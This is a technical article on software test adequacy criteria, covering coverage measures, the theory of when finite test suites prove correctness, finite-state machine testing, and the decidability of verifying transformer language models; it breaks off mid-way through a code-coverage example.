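# Test coverage and adequacy when a system's inputs are unbounded

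## What an adequacy criterion is, and why not every input can be tested

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Nearly every program has more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers need a rule for deciding when they have tried enough. Such a rule is called a test adequacy criterion. The most familiar criteria are based on the program's code, such as requiring tests to run every line at least once or take every branch. Others are based on the written requirements, the internal activity of a neural network, or the pattern of actual use.

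*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) traces research on test adequacy to the mid-1970s, when Goodenough and Gerhart argued that the central question of testing is what counts as an adequate test. Language models have made that question harder because their inputs can be whole documents or conversations that last for days.

### One small program

A courier charges 5 euros for parcels up to and including 10 kilograms and 12 euros for anything heavier. That sentence is the specification: it states what output is acceptable for each input. The inputs are weights in whole kilograms from 1 upwards, and the set of all of them is the input domain. A programmer who means to write "at most 10" writes this instead:

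```
charge(weight):
    if weight = 10 then return 5
    else return 12
```

The program overcharges for every parcel lighter than 10 kilograms because "at most 10" was coded as "equals 10". A tester who hasn't noticed picks the weights 10 and 11, because programmers often make mistakes at limits. Those two cases are the test suite, the finite set of test cases that the tester runs. The tester also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is acceptable, which here is the price list. The program returns 5 for the first parcel and 12 for the second, and both tests pass. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, gives the same coding mistake as a reason to test 9 as well.

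The parcel's weight is the whole input here. When a program has memory, its input must also include the state in which it starts. For a chatbot, that state includes the conversation so far. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, also counts the starting state as part of the input.

### The coverage formula

Were 10 and 11 enough? Most adequacy criteria settle this with a list. Somebody writes down the items that the tests should exercise, and then counts:

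coverage = (items exercised by at least one test ÷ items on the list) × 100%

Only the list changes from one criterion to the next. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the international standard on test techniques, has a separate coverage measure for each of twenty techniques. Five possible lists for the courier's program give these results for the suite of 10 and 11:

| Kind of item | Items on the list | Exercised | Coverage |
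|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | the comparison, "return 5", "return 12" | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Branches | comparison true, comparison false | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Cells | up to 10 kg, over 10 kg | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Values either side of the 10 kg limit | 10, 11 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The same values and their neighbours | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

On four of the five lists, a suite that a defective program passes gets a perfect score. The row for cells shows why. A cell is a group of inputs that testers treat as alike. According to ISTQB, the theory is that if one value in the group exposes a defect, any other value should expose it too. This is a guess about the program, and it is wrong here because the program handles weights 9 and 10 differently even though they belong to the same cell. The last list does better because it is based on a better guess about the mistakes programmers make at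 limits.

The formula also leaves out whether the outputs were right. As Zhu and colleagues point out, somebody must still check them against the specification, but the result does not affect the adequacy score. A tester could run the suite without an oracle and truthfully report 100% branch coverage.

### Three uses of a criterion

Zhu and colleagues write a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test suite t. If C returns only true or false, it is a stopping rule, and true means the tester may stop. If it returns a number between 0 and 1, it is a measurement. A tester can turn any measurement M into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold r and treating the suite as adequate whenever M(p, s, t) ≥ r. For example, a team does this when it requires 80% branch coverage before a release.

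A criterion can also guide the choice of further tests. The tester can pick tests that exercise the remaining items, which are 9 and 12 in the last row of the table. Formally, this version of the criterion takes only p and s and yields the class of all adequate suites, any of which will do.

These forms are closely related mathematically, but they need different amounts of justification. A guide is useful if the unexercised items are promising places to look for faults. A measurement is useful only if higher scores go with better testing. A stopping rule needs more justification than either, because there must be some reason to think that what remains untested does not matter enough to continue. Evidence that a criterion helps testers find faults is therefore not evidence that they can stop once they have satisfied it. In 1997, Zhu and colleagues judged that the exact relationship between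 any particular criterion and the correctness or reliability of software was unclear. They also noted that testing commonly stopped when the money or time ran out.

### How many inputs there are

Testing every input is practical only when the domain is small. If the courier refuses parcels over 30 kilograms, the domain has thirty members and a tester can try them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave an example where this is impractical. His university had a computer that, according to its documentation, could correctly multiply any two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

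Modern hardware could complete the exhaustive test in that example in about seven months, at a billion multiplications a second. But an ordinary modern processor uses 64-bit integers, for which there are 2^128 pairs, and testing them all at the same rate would take roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

Exhaustive testing is even less feasible for text. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, different prompts of exactly ten tokens. Running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would give about 4 × 10^26 tests, enough to cover every prompt of up to five tokens and about 0.04% of the six-token prompts.

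Most of those prompts are gibberish, and one might hope that the sensible ones are few enough to try. Suppose that at each point only ten tokens could sensibly come next. Ten-token prompts then number 10^10, which is ten seconds' work. But the count still grows tenfold with every token, and at 27 tokens, some twenty words of English, it passes everything that the tester could have run since the Big Bang. Cutting the vocabulary postpones the problem by a sentence or so. (Users can also type gibberish.)

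An unbounded input space can be infinite, or it can be finite but too large for any feasible number of tests. The courier's domain with no weight limit is infinite, so no finite suite could exhaust it. The set of pairs of 64-bit integers is finite but too large to test in full. The same is true of the inputs to a language model with a fixed context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of L tokens, the number of possible inputs is V + V² + … + V^L. The last term dominates, so the total is about 10^500,000 when V and L are both 100,000. In practice, a domain this large leaves the tester no better off than an infinite one, since nearly all inputs go untested either way and any conclusion about them needs a further assumption.

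Long sessions can make the domain infinite again. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, some assistants replace the older turns with a summary and continue. Each call to the model still has a finite input, but the conversation can be arbitrarily long. If the whole assistant is under test, the relevant input is part of a trajectory, which is the full sequence of user turns, outputs and document states. Without a cap on session length, there are infinitely many trajectories.

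Summaries also create a fault that tests of single calls cannot expose. Suppose a user asks in the first hour that nobody alter clause 4 of a contract, and the summary omits the request. The model then receives the same text as if the user had never asked, but the specification still requires different behaviour in the two cases. A tester also cannot write out all the inputs beforehand, because later inputs to multi-turn systems often depend on earlier outputs, as Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*.

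### What a tester might be claiming

A listener who hears that a system "passed its tests" could take that to mean at least three different things. Universal correctness means that every input in the domain gets an acceptable output. A low failure rate means that an input drawn from a stated probability distribution, often the distribution of inputs in actual use, seldom gets an unacceptable output. Resistance to search means that a determined searcher with a stated budget and stated access to the system will not find a failure.

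The courier's faulty program is not universally correct, and its failure rate depends on who uses it. The rate is 0.1% at a freight depot where one parcel in a thousand weighs less than 10 kilograms, and close to 100% at a bookshop, where almost every parcel is that light. A searcher would find the fault within a minute at either place.

Universal correctness implies the other two claims, but neither of them implies it. A model might behave well on all ten-token prompts except one. If every prompt is equally likely, its failure rate is only 10^-50, but whether it resists search depends on things the rate does not capture, such as whether the prompt has leaked, or whether similar prompts produce slightly odd outputs that a patient person could follow to it. Resistance to search is some evidence of a low failure rate, because a searcher can always draw inputs at random from the distribution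 of use. A system that withstands n such draws probably does not fail much more often than once in n. The section on failure rates covers the numerical bounds.

Dijkstra argued that a multiplier must be correct for all inputs, even though it will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its whole working life. Nobody knows in advance which multiplications those will be, and programmers can write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers only if the multiplier is right for all of them. He also argued from program size, since a program with N components, each correct with probability p, is correct as a whole with a probability of something like p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is 37%.

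This argument is strong for multipliers and for anything else people build on without looking inside. It is weaker for a system whose users read each answer and can reject it, since a low failure rate may be all they need. If strangers can send the system any input they like, a low average failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance, and the claim that matters is that failures are hard to find even for someone searching for them.

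### Random outputs and missing oracles

So far we have assumed that each input has one output. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a good answer in one run and a bad one in another. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero does not reliably prevent this. Dobslaw and colleagues cite evidence that repeated queries can give inconsistent outputs even at that setting.

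One run of an input samples only one of its possible outputs. If a prompt produces an unacceptable answer 1% of the time, one run has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and a hundred independent runs still have about a 37% chance of missing it. A tester also has to specify whether universal correctness means that no possible output is unacceptable, or that the chance of an unacceptable output stays below some figure on every input.

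Dobslaw and colleagues separate an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs of the same input. How to combine them depends on the requirement. If a response must follow a given data format, a violation in any run should fail the test. If it should be polite, a majority of polite runs may be enough. The three open-source testing tools they examined, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, had no aggregation step and treated each run as a separate result.

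All of this assumes that an oracle exists. For the courier, it was a price list. No such list exists for "summarise this contract in plain English", which has countless acceptable answers, and two lawyers may disagree about whether an omitted clause matters. A program can check that the summary has fewer than 200 words, or that every party it names appears in the contract, but deciding whether the summary is fair to the contract takes judgement.

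This difficulty is older than language models. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that practitioners do not often write specifications, let alone formal ones, and that a human is the last resort when every automatic method falls short. They define an ideal oracle as one that always gives the right answer, but say that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, regards oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

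A common heuristic today is to have a second language model judge the outputs of the first. The second model can check thousands of outputs, but its mistakes affect the results. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 outputs are unacceptable, and that the judge catches 18 of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It will reject about 118 outputs, about 100 of them good. Someone has to read all 118 to find the 18 bad ones, and the judge will still have missed two.

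### Dijkstra's remark

In the same notes as the multiplier example, Dijkstra famously wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". ISTQB still teaches a version of this as the first of its seven principles. The second is that exhaustive testing is infeasible except in trivial cases.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. The courier example with the 30-kilogram limit is such a case, provided that the program always gives the same output for the same input and the price list is right. The remark is also only about whether a program is correct on every input. Someone who tests a sample of inputs from actual use and sees no failures has learned something about the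 failure rate, even though bugs may remain.

Quotations of Dijkstra's remark tend to drop the condition he attached to it. He presented the remark as a corollary of an argument about black boxes, mechanisms that one can only feed with inputs and watch. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes the way out, which is to study the internal structure until one can say that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". The courier's program shows how. Suppose the tester reads the code and learns only that it makes a single comparison between the weight and the number 10, charging 5 euros if the comparison holds and 12 if it does not. The programmer could have used any of six comparisons (equal, unequal, less, at most, more, at least), and each gives a different pattern of charges for the weights 9, 10 and 11. Only "at most" gives 5, 5 and 12. If the tester has read the code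 correctly, three passing tests would then establish the right charge for all of the infinitely many possible weights.

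## When passing a finite set of tests proves correctness

Three tests settled the courier's charges for every weight because the tester also knew something about the code. Tests alone could not have done it. Take any finite test suite and any untested input for which some output would be unacceptable. A programmer can always write a program that looks up the right answers for the tested inputs in a table and returns an unacceptable output for the untested one. If the tests are 9, 10, 11 and 12 kilograms, this program will do:

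```
charge(weight):
    if weight = 9 or weight = 10 then return 5
    else return 12
```

The table passes all four tests but charges 12 euros instead of 5 for an 8-kilogram parcel. A longer suite would catch this error, but as long as any weight is untested, some other table will pass the longer suite and be wrong about that weight.

Probably no programmer would write such a thing, but the tests did not establish that. It is a test hypothesis, an assumption about the system under which passing the tests implies something about untested inputs. (This assumption is harder to defend for a language model whose training data included the test questions, since the model may have memorised the answers.) Every proof of correctness from an incomplete set of tests needs a test hypothesis, and it is difficult to find one that is strong enough to support the proof and that somebody can know to be true.

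### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, asked what a criterion would need for one passing suite to prove a program correct. Their answer was a pair of properties, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out in logical notation. Let D be the input domain, and let OK(d) mean that the program's output on input d is acceptable. A suite T is successful if OK(t) holds for every t in T. For a given program:

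- A criterion is reliable if all the suites that satisfy it agree, so that either all of them are successful or none is.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever OK(d) is false for some d in D, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion is unsuccessful.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, and one suite that satisfies it succeeds, then the program is correct on all of D. If the program were wrong on some input, then by validity some suite that satisfies the criterion would fail. By reliability, every suite that satisfies it would then fail, including the one that succeeded, which is a contradiction.

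The courier's original faulty program, which charges 5 euros only at exactly 10 kilograms, shows that a criterion can have one property without the other. The criterion "one weight from each cell" is valid for this program because the program fails the suite of 9 and 11, but it isn't reliable because the program passes the suite of 10 and 11. The criterion "exactly the weights 10 and 11" is reliable because only one suite satisfies it, but it isn't valid because the program passes that suite.

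Goodenough and Gerhart knew that the theorem was useful only to someone who could show that a test was reliable, and they gave examples in which running every statement or path was not enough. Zhu and colleagues report that Howden showed in 1976 that, in general, no computable criterion is both reliable and valid. One way to see why is through the halting problem, Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

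No algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite test suite that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a second program that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If the specification requires 0 for every n, the second program is correct exactly when M never stops. The second program always finishes, so we could run it on the suite the algorithm produced for it. A failed test would mean that M stops, and passing every test would mean, by the theorem, that M never stops.

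A test that reveals the fault may still exist. If M stops after exactly five million steps, the input 5,000,000 exposes the fault, but there is no general method for finding such an input.

Weyuker and Ostrand raised a different difficulty in 1980. They showed that, for any one program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has faults but every suite satisfying the criterion succeeds, which makes the criterion reliable. If the program is correct, every suite succeeds and every criterion has both properties, even "test 10 kilograms and nothing else". Whether a criterion has both properties therefore depends on which faults the program contains, which the tester doesn't know. Editing the program can also change the answer.

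Bougé concludes that testing in this sense is a special case of proving. Part of the proof is a calculation, which the tester does by running the tests. The rest is an argument that the criterion is reliable and valid, which running the program cannot provide.

### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, gave criteria a more modest job. She held that the purpose of testing is to uncover errors and that an adequacy criterion measures how well the testing went. She then asked which properties any reasonable criterion based on a program's code should have. Her first three axioms are:

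- **Applicability.** For every program, some finite suite is adequate.
- **Non-exhaustive applicability.** For at least one program, some suite is adequate without containing every input.
- **Monotonicity.** An adequate suite remains adequate when the tester adds more tests.

Weyuker's applicability axiom requires that every program have a finite adequate test suite. She could require this even when the domain is infinite because she assumed that a programming language can represent only finitely many numbers. Branch coverage breaks the axiom, since some programs contain branches that no input can reach. A tester whose suite has taken 80% of the branches may not know whether to look for more tests or to stop, because the remaining branches may be unreachable.

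Weyuker proved that if a monotonic criterion also requires the program to give the right output on every test in the suite, only a correct program can satisfy it. Suppose a suite T is adequate for a program that gives a wrong output on some input t. By monotonicity, T with t added is also adequate. But the program fails on t, so the larger suite does not meet the requirement and cannot be adequate. This is a contradiction, so no such t exists.

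No test suite is therefore adequate for an incorrect program, so the applicability axiom fails. Weyuker considered monotonicity too important to give up, so she left correct results out of the definition of adequacy. This gives a principled reason for the oddity in the coverage formula, which does not depend on whether the outputs were right.

Many software teams in effect make the opposite choice. Their rule for a release is something like "full branch coverage, and all tests pass". Such a rule isn't monotonic. The courier's faulty program satisfies it with the suite of 10 and 11, and stops satisfying it when somebody adds 9. A program that meets the rule may be correct, or it may be waiting for that extra test. (Weyuker's axioms on programs composed from other programs matter more for repeated edits.)

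### Testing against a set of alternatives

Although no suite can exclude every wrong program, a suite might exclude all the wrong programs that could plausibly be under test. *A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) builds on this idea. It starts with a set of candidate functions that the system might be computing and marks some of them as acceptable. A suite is complete if, for every acceptable candidate and every unacceptable one, at least one test gives outputs that distinguish the two. Running a complete suite shows whether the system is correct, provided the system is one of the candidates.

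A finite test suite can be complete even when there are infinitely many candidates. In one example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the tester knows that a program computes a function from whole numbers to whole numbers that is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and the specification accepts only the increasing ones. There are infinitely many functions of each kind, but the inputs 3 and 5 are a complete suite, since the function is increasing exactly when its value at 3 is below its value at 5. They say that whether a finite complete suite exists depends on how simple the border is between correct and incorrect candidates.

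The courier's program shows how the suite grows as the tester assumes less. The six comparison operators are the same as before.

| What the program might be | A complete suite |
|---|---|
| One comparison with the number 10, using any of the six operators | 9, 10 |
| The same, or a program that always charges 5 euros | 9, 10, 11 |
| One comparison with any whole number, using any of the six operators | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
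| Any program at all | No finite suite |

In the first row, only "at most" gives 5 euros at both 9 and 10, so a third test adds nothing. The third row needs all four weights, because the program "equals 10" would pass without the test at 9, and "does not equal 11" would pass without the test at 12. These four weights also form the longest list of boundary values in the courier's coverage table, so 100% coverage of that list proves the program correct if any mistake must belong to a definite class. In *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, Bernot (1992) states more generally that the hypotheses express the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and that the size of the test set depends on how strong the hypotheses are.

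Such a proof fails if the real program is not among the candidates, and the tests do not reveal when this happens. It can also be impossible to establish that a suite is complete. If a candidate passes every test, someone must determine whether it is wrong or just a correct program written differently, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. The halting argument above shows this, because its second program is equivalent to "always return 0" exactly when M never stops. This problem arises constantly in mutation testing, which uses mutants as the candidates, as the section on code coverage describes.

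### Polynomials and sorting networks

Some hypotheses come from mathematics. Suppose the correct function is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d, and the tester knows that the program also computes such a polynomial. Then any d + 1 different inputs are a complete suite, because the difference between the two polynomials has degree at most d, and a non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most d roots. If the program passes all d + 1 tests, the difference is zero at d + 1 points, so it must be zero everywhere.

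The sum of the first n square numbers is a polynomial of degree 3 in n. If a program computes a polynomial of degree at most 3 and returns 0, 1, 5 and 14 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is right for every n. Three tests would not be enough, because a program that wrongly adds n(n − 1)(n − 2) to the answer is still right at 0, 1 and 2.

A tester can sometimes establish the hypothesis by reading the code. A program that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, without branches, computes a polynomial, and k multiplications give a degree of at most 2^k. The arithmetic has to be exact, though. Unsigned 64-bit arithmetic drops multiples of 2^64, so the function 2^63 · x gives 0 for every even x and 2^63 for every odd x. It has degree 1, but tests at 0 and 2 would not distinguish it from a program that always returns 0. Extra variables also make the suite grow quickly. With n variables and degree at most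 d in each, a grid of (d + 1)^n points is enough. Ten variables with degree 3 in each would need 1,048,576 tests on such a grid.

A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare the items in positions i and j, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". The zero-one principle states that if a network sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it also sorts every sequence of numbers. To prove this, suppose that a network fails on some sequence of numbers, leaving a number y directly before a smaller one. Replace every input number with 1 if it is at least y and with 0 if it is less. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so taking the smaller or larger of two items gives the same result whether the replacement is made before or after. The network's new output is therefore its old output with each number replaced. That output has a 1 directly before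 a 0, so the network also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones.

For 16 items, 2^16 or 65,536 tests thus replace an infinite domain. This assumes that the positions compared never depend on the data. An ordinary sorting program that leaves any list containing the number 7 unsorted would pass all of those tests.

### Finite-state machines

The best-developed theory of complete suites is about finite-state machines, which have a finite number of internal states. For each input, the current state and the input alone determine the machine's output and its next state, which may be the one it is already in.

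Suppose a document accepts two inputs, t to toggle its protection against changes and e to attempt an edit.

| State | Input e | Input t |
|---|---|---|
| Open (at the start) | "edited", stays open | "ok", becomes protected |
| Protected | "refused", stays protected | "ok", becomes open |

Even with two states and two inputs, there are infinitely many input sequences. Chow's W-method, published in 1978, selects a finite number of them. Let n be the number of states in the specification, after merging any states that behave identically, and let m be the largest number of states that the real system might have. The tester then proceeds as follows:

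1. Find a sequence that reaches each state of the specification. Here the empty sequence reaches "open" and t reaches "protected".
2. Add every one-step extension of those sequences, so that the suite exercises every transition. This gives the empty sequence, t, e, tt and te.
3. Extend each of these by every possible sequence of up to m − n further inputs. If m = n, this adds nothing.
4. After each result, apply a set of sequences, called W, whose outputs tell all the states of the specification apart. Here W contains only e, because an edit succeeds in one state and not in the other.

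With m = 2, this gives e, te, ee, tte and tee. The first two are the beginnings of longer sequences, so only ee, tte and tee need to be run, each on a fresh document. If the system is a deterministic machine with at most two states and passes these three tests, it responds correctly to every sequence of edits and toggles, however long. For instance, if a refused edit silently removed the protection, tee would end in "edited" and the test would fail. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a cruder result, that testing all sequences of length up to 2n + 1 is enough for machines with at most n states. For this document, that means running all 32 sequences of length five.

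The sequences from step 1 must lead the real system to n different states, since the sequences in W produced different outputs there. The proof then uses a fact that *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) gives as a lemma: if the system has more reachable states, trying every input from the states reached so far must reach a new one. After m − n rounds of this, no states are left to discover. The remaining inputs exercise each transition, and the sequences in W check which state it led to.

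The bound m is essential. A defective system might let the user protect the document once and remove the protection once, then answer "ok" to further toggles but do nothing. It has three states and passes all three tests. The sequence ttte exposes the fault, and the W-method includes that sequence if the tester sets m to 3. But the suite then has six tests, and each further state doubles the number. At m = 12 there are 3,072 tests, and at m = 32 more than three billion. With twenty possible inputs instead of two, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by twenty. Without a bound, no finite suite is complete, because exposing a fault may take a longer sequence than any in the suite.

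Engineers can reduce the testing effort by proving only that a system meets selected requirements. Huang and Peleska's strategy lets the tester choose the critical requirements and specify acceptable deviations. For example, a speed monitor on a train should trigger the service brakes when the train goes too fast, but triggering the emergency brakes would also be safe. Any system that passes the tests is guaranteed to meet the chosen requirements, under the same kind of bound on its states. A system that fails has departed from the specification somewhere, though perhaps only in a way unrelated to those requirements. In their experiments, the strategy took 20% to 60% less effort than testing for full agreement with the specification.

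### Uniformity and regularity

For most programs, nobody can give a useful bound on the states or a mathematical form for the function, so testers rely on weaker-sounding assumptions about how the program treats similar inputs. According to Bougé, Weyuker and Ostrand saw the central problem of testing as drawing a conclusion about infinitely many inputs from finitely many results. Their proposal rests on the same assumption as the courier's cells, known as the uniformity hypothesis, that a program handles either all the inputs in a cell correctly or none of them. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre used it in their theory of test selection together with a regularity hypothesis, the assumption that if a program is right on every input up to some size k, it is right on inputs of every size.

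The uniformity and regularity hypotheses can be combined. Suppose the courier's program now adds up the charges for a list of parcels. Under uniformity, the tester needs only one weight for parcels up to 10 kilograms and one for heavier parcels. Under regularity with k = 3, the tester needs only lists of up to three parcels. That leaves 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 non-empty lists, and if both hypotheses hold, passing those 14 tests proves the program correct for every order.

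Both hypotheses can easily be false. The courier's original mistake breaks uniformity. A program that reserves memory for 100 parcels and ignores the rest breaks regularity, and tests on lists of three parcels would not reveal the fault. A single failure elsewhere in a cell refutes uniformity for that cell, but passing tests cannot confirm it unless they cover the whole cell. Support has to come from other evidence, such as reading the code and finding that every weight in the cell takes the same simple path through it. Stating the hypotheses explicitly at least shows a reviewer what to check, which reporting "all 14 tests passed" does not. For example, a reviewer who reads "regular from three parcels upwards" may ask what happens at 101.

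### Which hypothesis a language model could satisfy

Many language models satisfy the hypothesis behind the W-method, although they are not sorting networks and do not compute polynomials of any useful degree. A chatbot with a fixed context window, finite-precision arithmetic and a deterministic way of choosing tokens is a finite-state machine, whose state is the text in the window. However, it can have as many states as there are texts that fit in the window, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states beyond those in the specification. The method also needs that specification to be a machine, and nobody has one for a task such as summarising a contract fairly.

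*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that most of those states behave identically, which would allow a much smaller m. The paper studies transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers that use attention, a step that combines information from different positions in the text according to how well they match. In the paper's simplified model, attention picks exactly one position each time, and the network either accepts or rejects a text.

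Every fixed-precision transformer provably has an equivalent finite automaton (a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects), even for texts of unlimited length, so a finite m always exists. But the automaton can need doubly exponentially many states. For example, a network whose size grows only polynomially in N can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 for N = 10.

The same construction is bad news for regularity. The smallest text that the network accepts has a length of at least 2^(2^N), so a tester who tried every shorter text would see nothing but rejections and might conclude that it rejects everything. These are networks that the researchers designed by hand, and Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training can produce such compact ones. (How trained models handle long inputs is an empirical matter for the section on long contexts.)

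Regularity would be safe to assume if a tester could calculate a sufficient k from the size of the system. Learning researchers have studied the same question for C-RASP, a small programming language used to describe which tasks transformers learn to perform on inputs of any length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs in general. For any formula that calculates a test length from program size, some pair of programs will agree on every text up to that length but differ on a longer one. An exponential bound does exist for a restricted version of the language that can express the same tasks as fixed-precision transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a matching result for the number of examples a learner needs, which is exponential in the size of the smallest program for the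 task. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends computable bounds to fixed-precision transformers with multiple layers.

Random sampling of tokens can also prevent tests from proving correctness. Rodríguez and colleagues compare a correct machine that always answers b to some input with a faulty one that answers either b or c. The faulty machine might answer b in every test, so even an infinite suite is not certain to expose it. A tester who knows something about the probabilities can still draw a statistical conclusion. Rodríguez and colleagues also assume that every test starts from the same state. Opening a new conversation usually achieves this for a chatbot, unless it keeps memories between conversations.

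The remaining assumption is uniformity, which people make whenever they test a model on one phrasing of a request and draw conclusions about other phrasings. For a program, they could support this assumption by reading the code, but reading the weights of a large network does not yet provide comparable support.

### Deciding whether any input produces a given output

An algorithm that analyses the weights might succeed where tests fail. To guarantee that a model never produces a certain output, a company would need proof that no input leads to it. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a basic version of this problem in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, using transformer encoders that read a whole text and return a number. An encoder accepts a text if the number is 1. They asked whether an algorithm can decide, for every encoder in some class, if it accepts at least one text. Sälzer,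 Köcher and colleagues (2025) later settled a case the earlier paper had left open, in *The Counting Power of Transformers*.

Whether passing a finite set of tests proves a network correct depends on the network's exact design. Softmax, the usual method of turning attention scores into weights, gives every position some weight. Hardmax divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Positional encodings are numbers that mark each token's position in the text, and masking restricts attention to earlier (or later) positions.

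| Networks | Arithmetic | Text length | Can an algorithm decide? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, a small neural network inside the scoring step, positional encodings that include position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i | Unlimited precision | Unlimited | No | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| The same | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length | Unlimited | No | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
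| Softmax, two attention layers, no positional encodings, no masking | Unlimited precision | Unlimited | No | Sälzer and colleagues, 2025 |
| Any encoder that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time | Any | At most n tokens | Yes, in NP | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Softmax or hardmax, positional encodings that repeat periodically | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
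| Fixed-precision encoders with arbitrary positional encodings | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Attention to one position at a time, with masking | Fixed precision or exact fractions | Unlimited | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME is the equivalent class for exponential time. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class itself. In the table's NP result, difficulty is measured as a function of n itself, and the problem is NP-complete if the class of encoders includes those in the first row.

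The proof for the first row uses a puzzle in which square tiles are laid in rows of one, two, three and so on. Rules set which tiles may be neighbours and which tiles must come first and last. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid tiling exists. For each set, the 2024 paper describes a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that list a valid tiling row by row. An algorithm for the encoder problem would therefore decide whether a valid tiling exists, which no algorithm can do for every set. This proof needs hardmax. The later result for softmax instead uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

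With fixed-width arithmetic, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any sufficiently long text it accepts contains stretches that can be cut without changing the result. If the encoder accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of length at most 2^p, where p is a polynomial in the encoder's size. This amounts to a regularity hypothesis with a proof, and the texts up to that length form a complete test suite for whether the encoder accepts anything. But if p were only 100, the longest of those texts would have about 10^30 tokens.

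Masking can make Bergsträßer and colleagues' problem even harder. When each position attends only to earlier ones, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard if ties between equally good matches go to the latest, but drops to NEXPTIME if they go to the earliest.

A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed-width arithmetic, so the undecidability results do not apply to a single call, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The results become relevant again for systems that can write unlimited intermediate text. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that such systems, with attention scores scaled by the logarithm of the text length, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Deciding whether some input ever leads to a given output is then as hard as the halting problem.

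Worst-case results do not determine how hard a particular trained network is to analyse, nor do they rule out tools that sometimes return "don't know". Such tools have improved over the past decade for simpler networks without attention, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition, but Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers still largely out of reach. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise mentions only a few works on verifying transformers.

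The problem is hard even for tiny networks and texts of limited length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies transformers with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. A single text can prove that such a network leaks a forbidden output, and anyone can check this by running the network once. Proving that no text up to the length limit causes a leak is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some of these networks never leak within the limit but have no short proof of this.

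## Coverage of program code

Testers rarely have a hypothesis about a program that is strong enough for a finite test suite to prove it correct. They usually settle for checking whether their tests have at least run all of the code, and "all of the code" can be defined in several ways.

Suppose an assistant that edits shared documents has to check who may change them. The specification says that the owner may always edit a document, and that an invited colleague may edit it unless it is locked. A setting called "notify" controls whether the owner gets a message about the outcome. A programmer writes:

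```
request_edit(owner, invited, locked, notify):
    result = "refused"
    if (owner or invited) and not locked then
        apply the edit
        result = "edited"
    if notify then
        send the result to the owner
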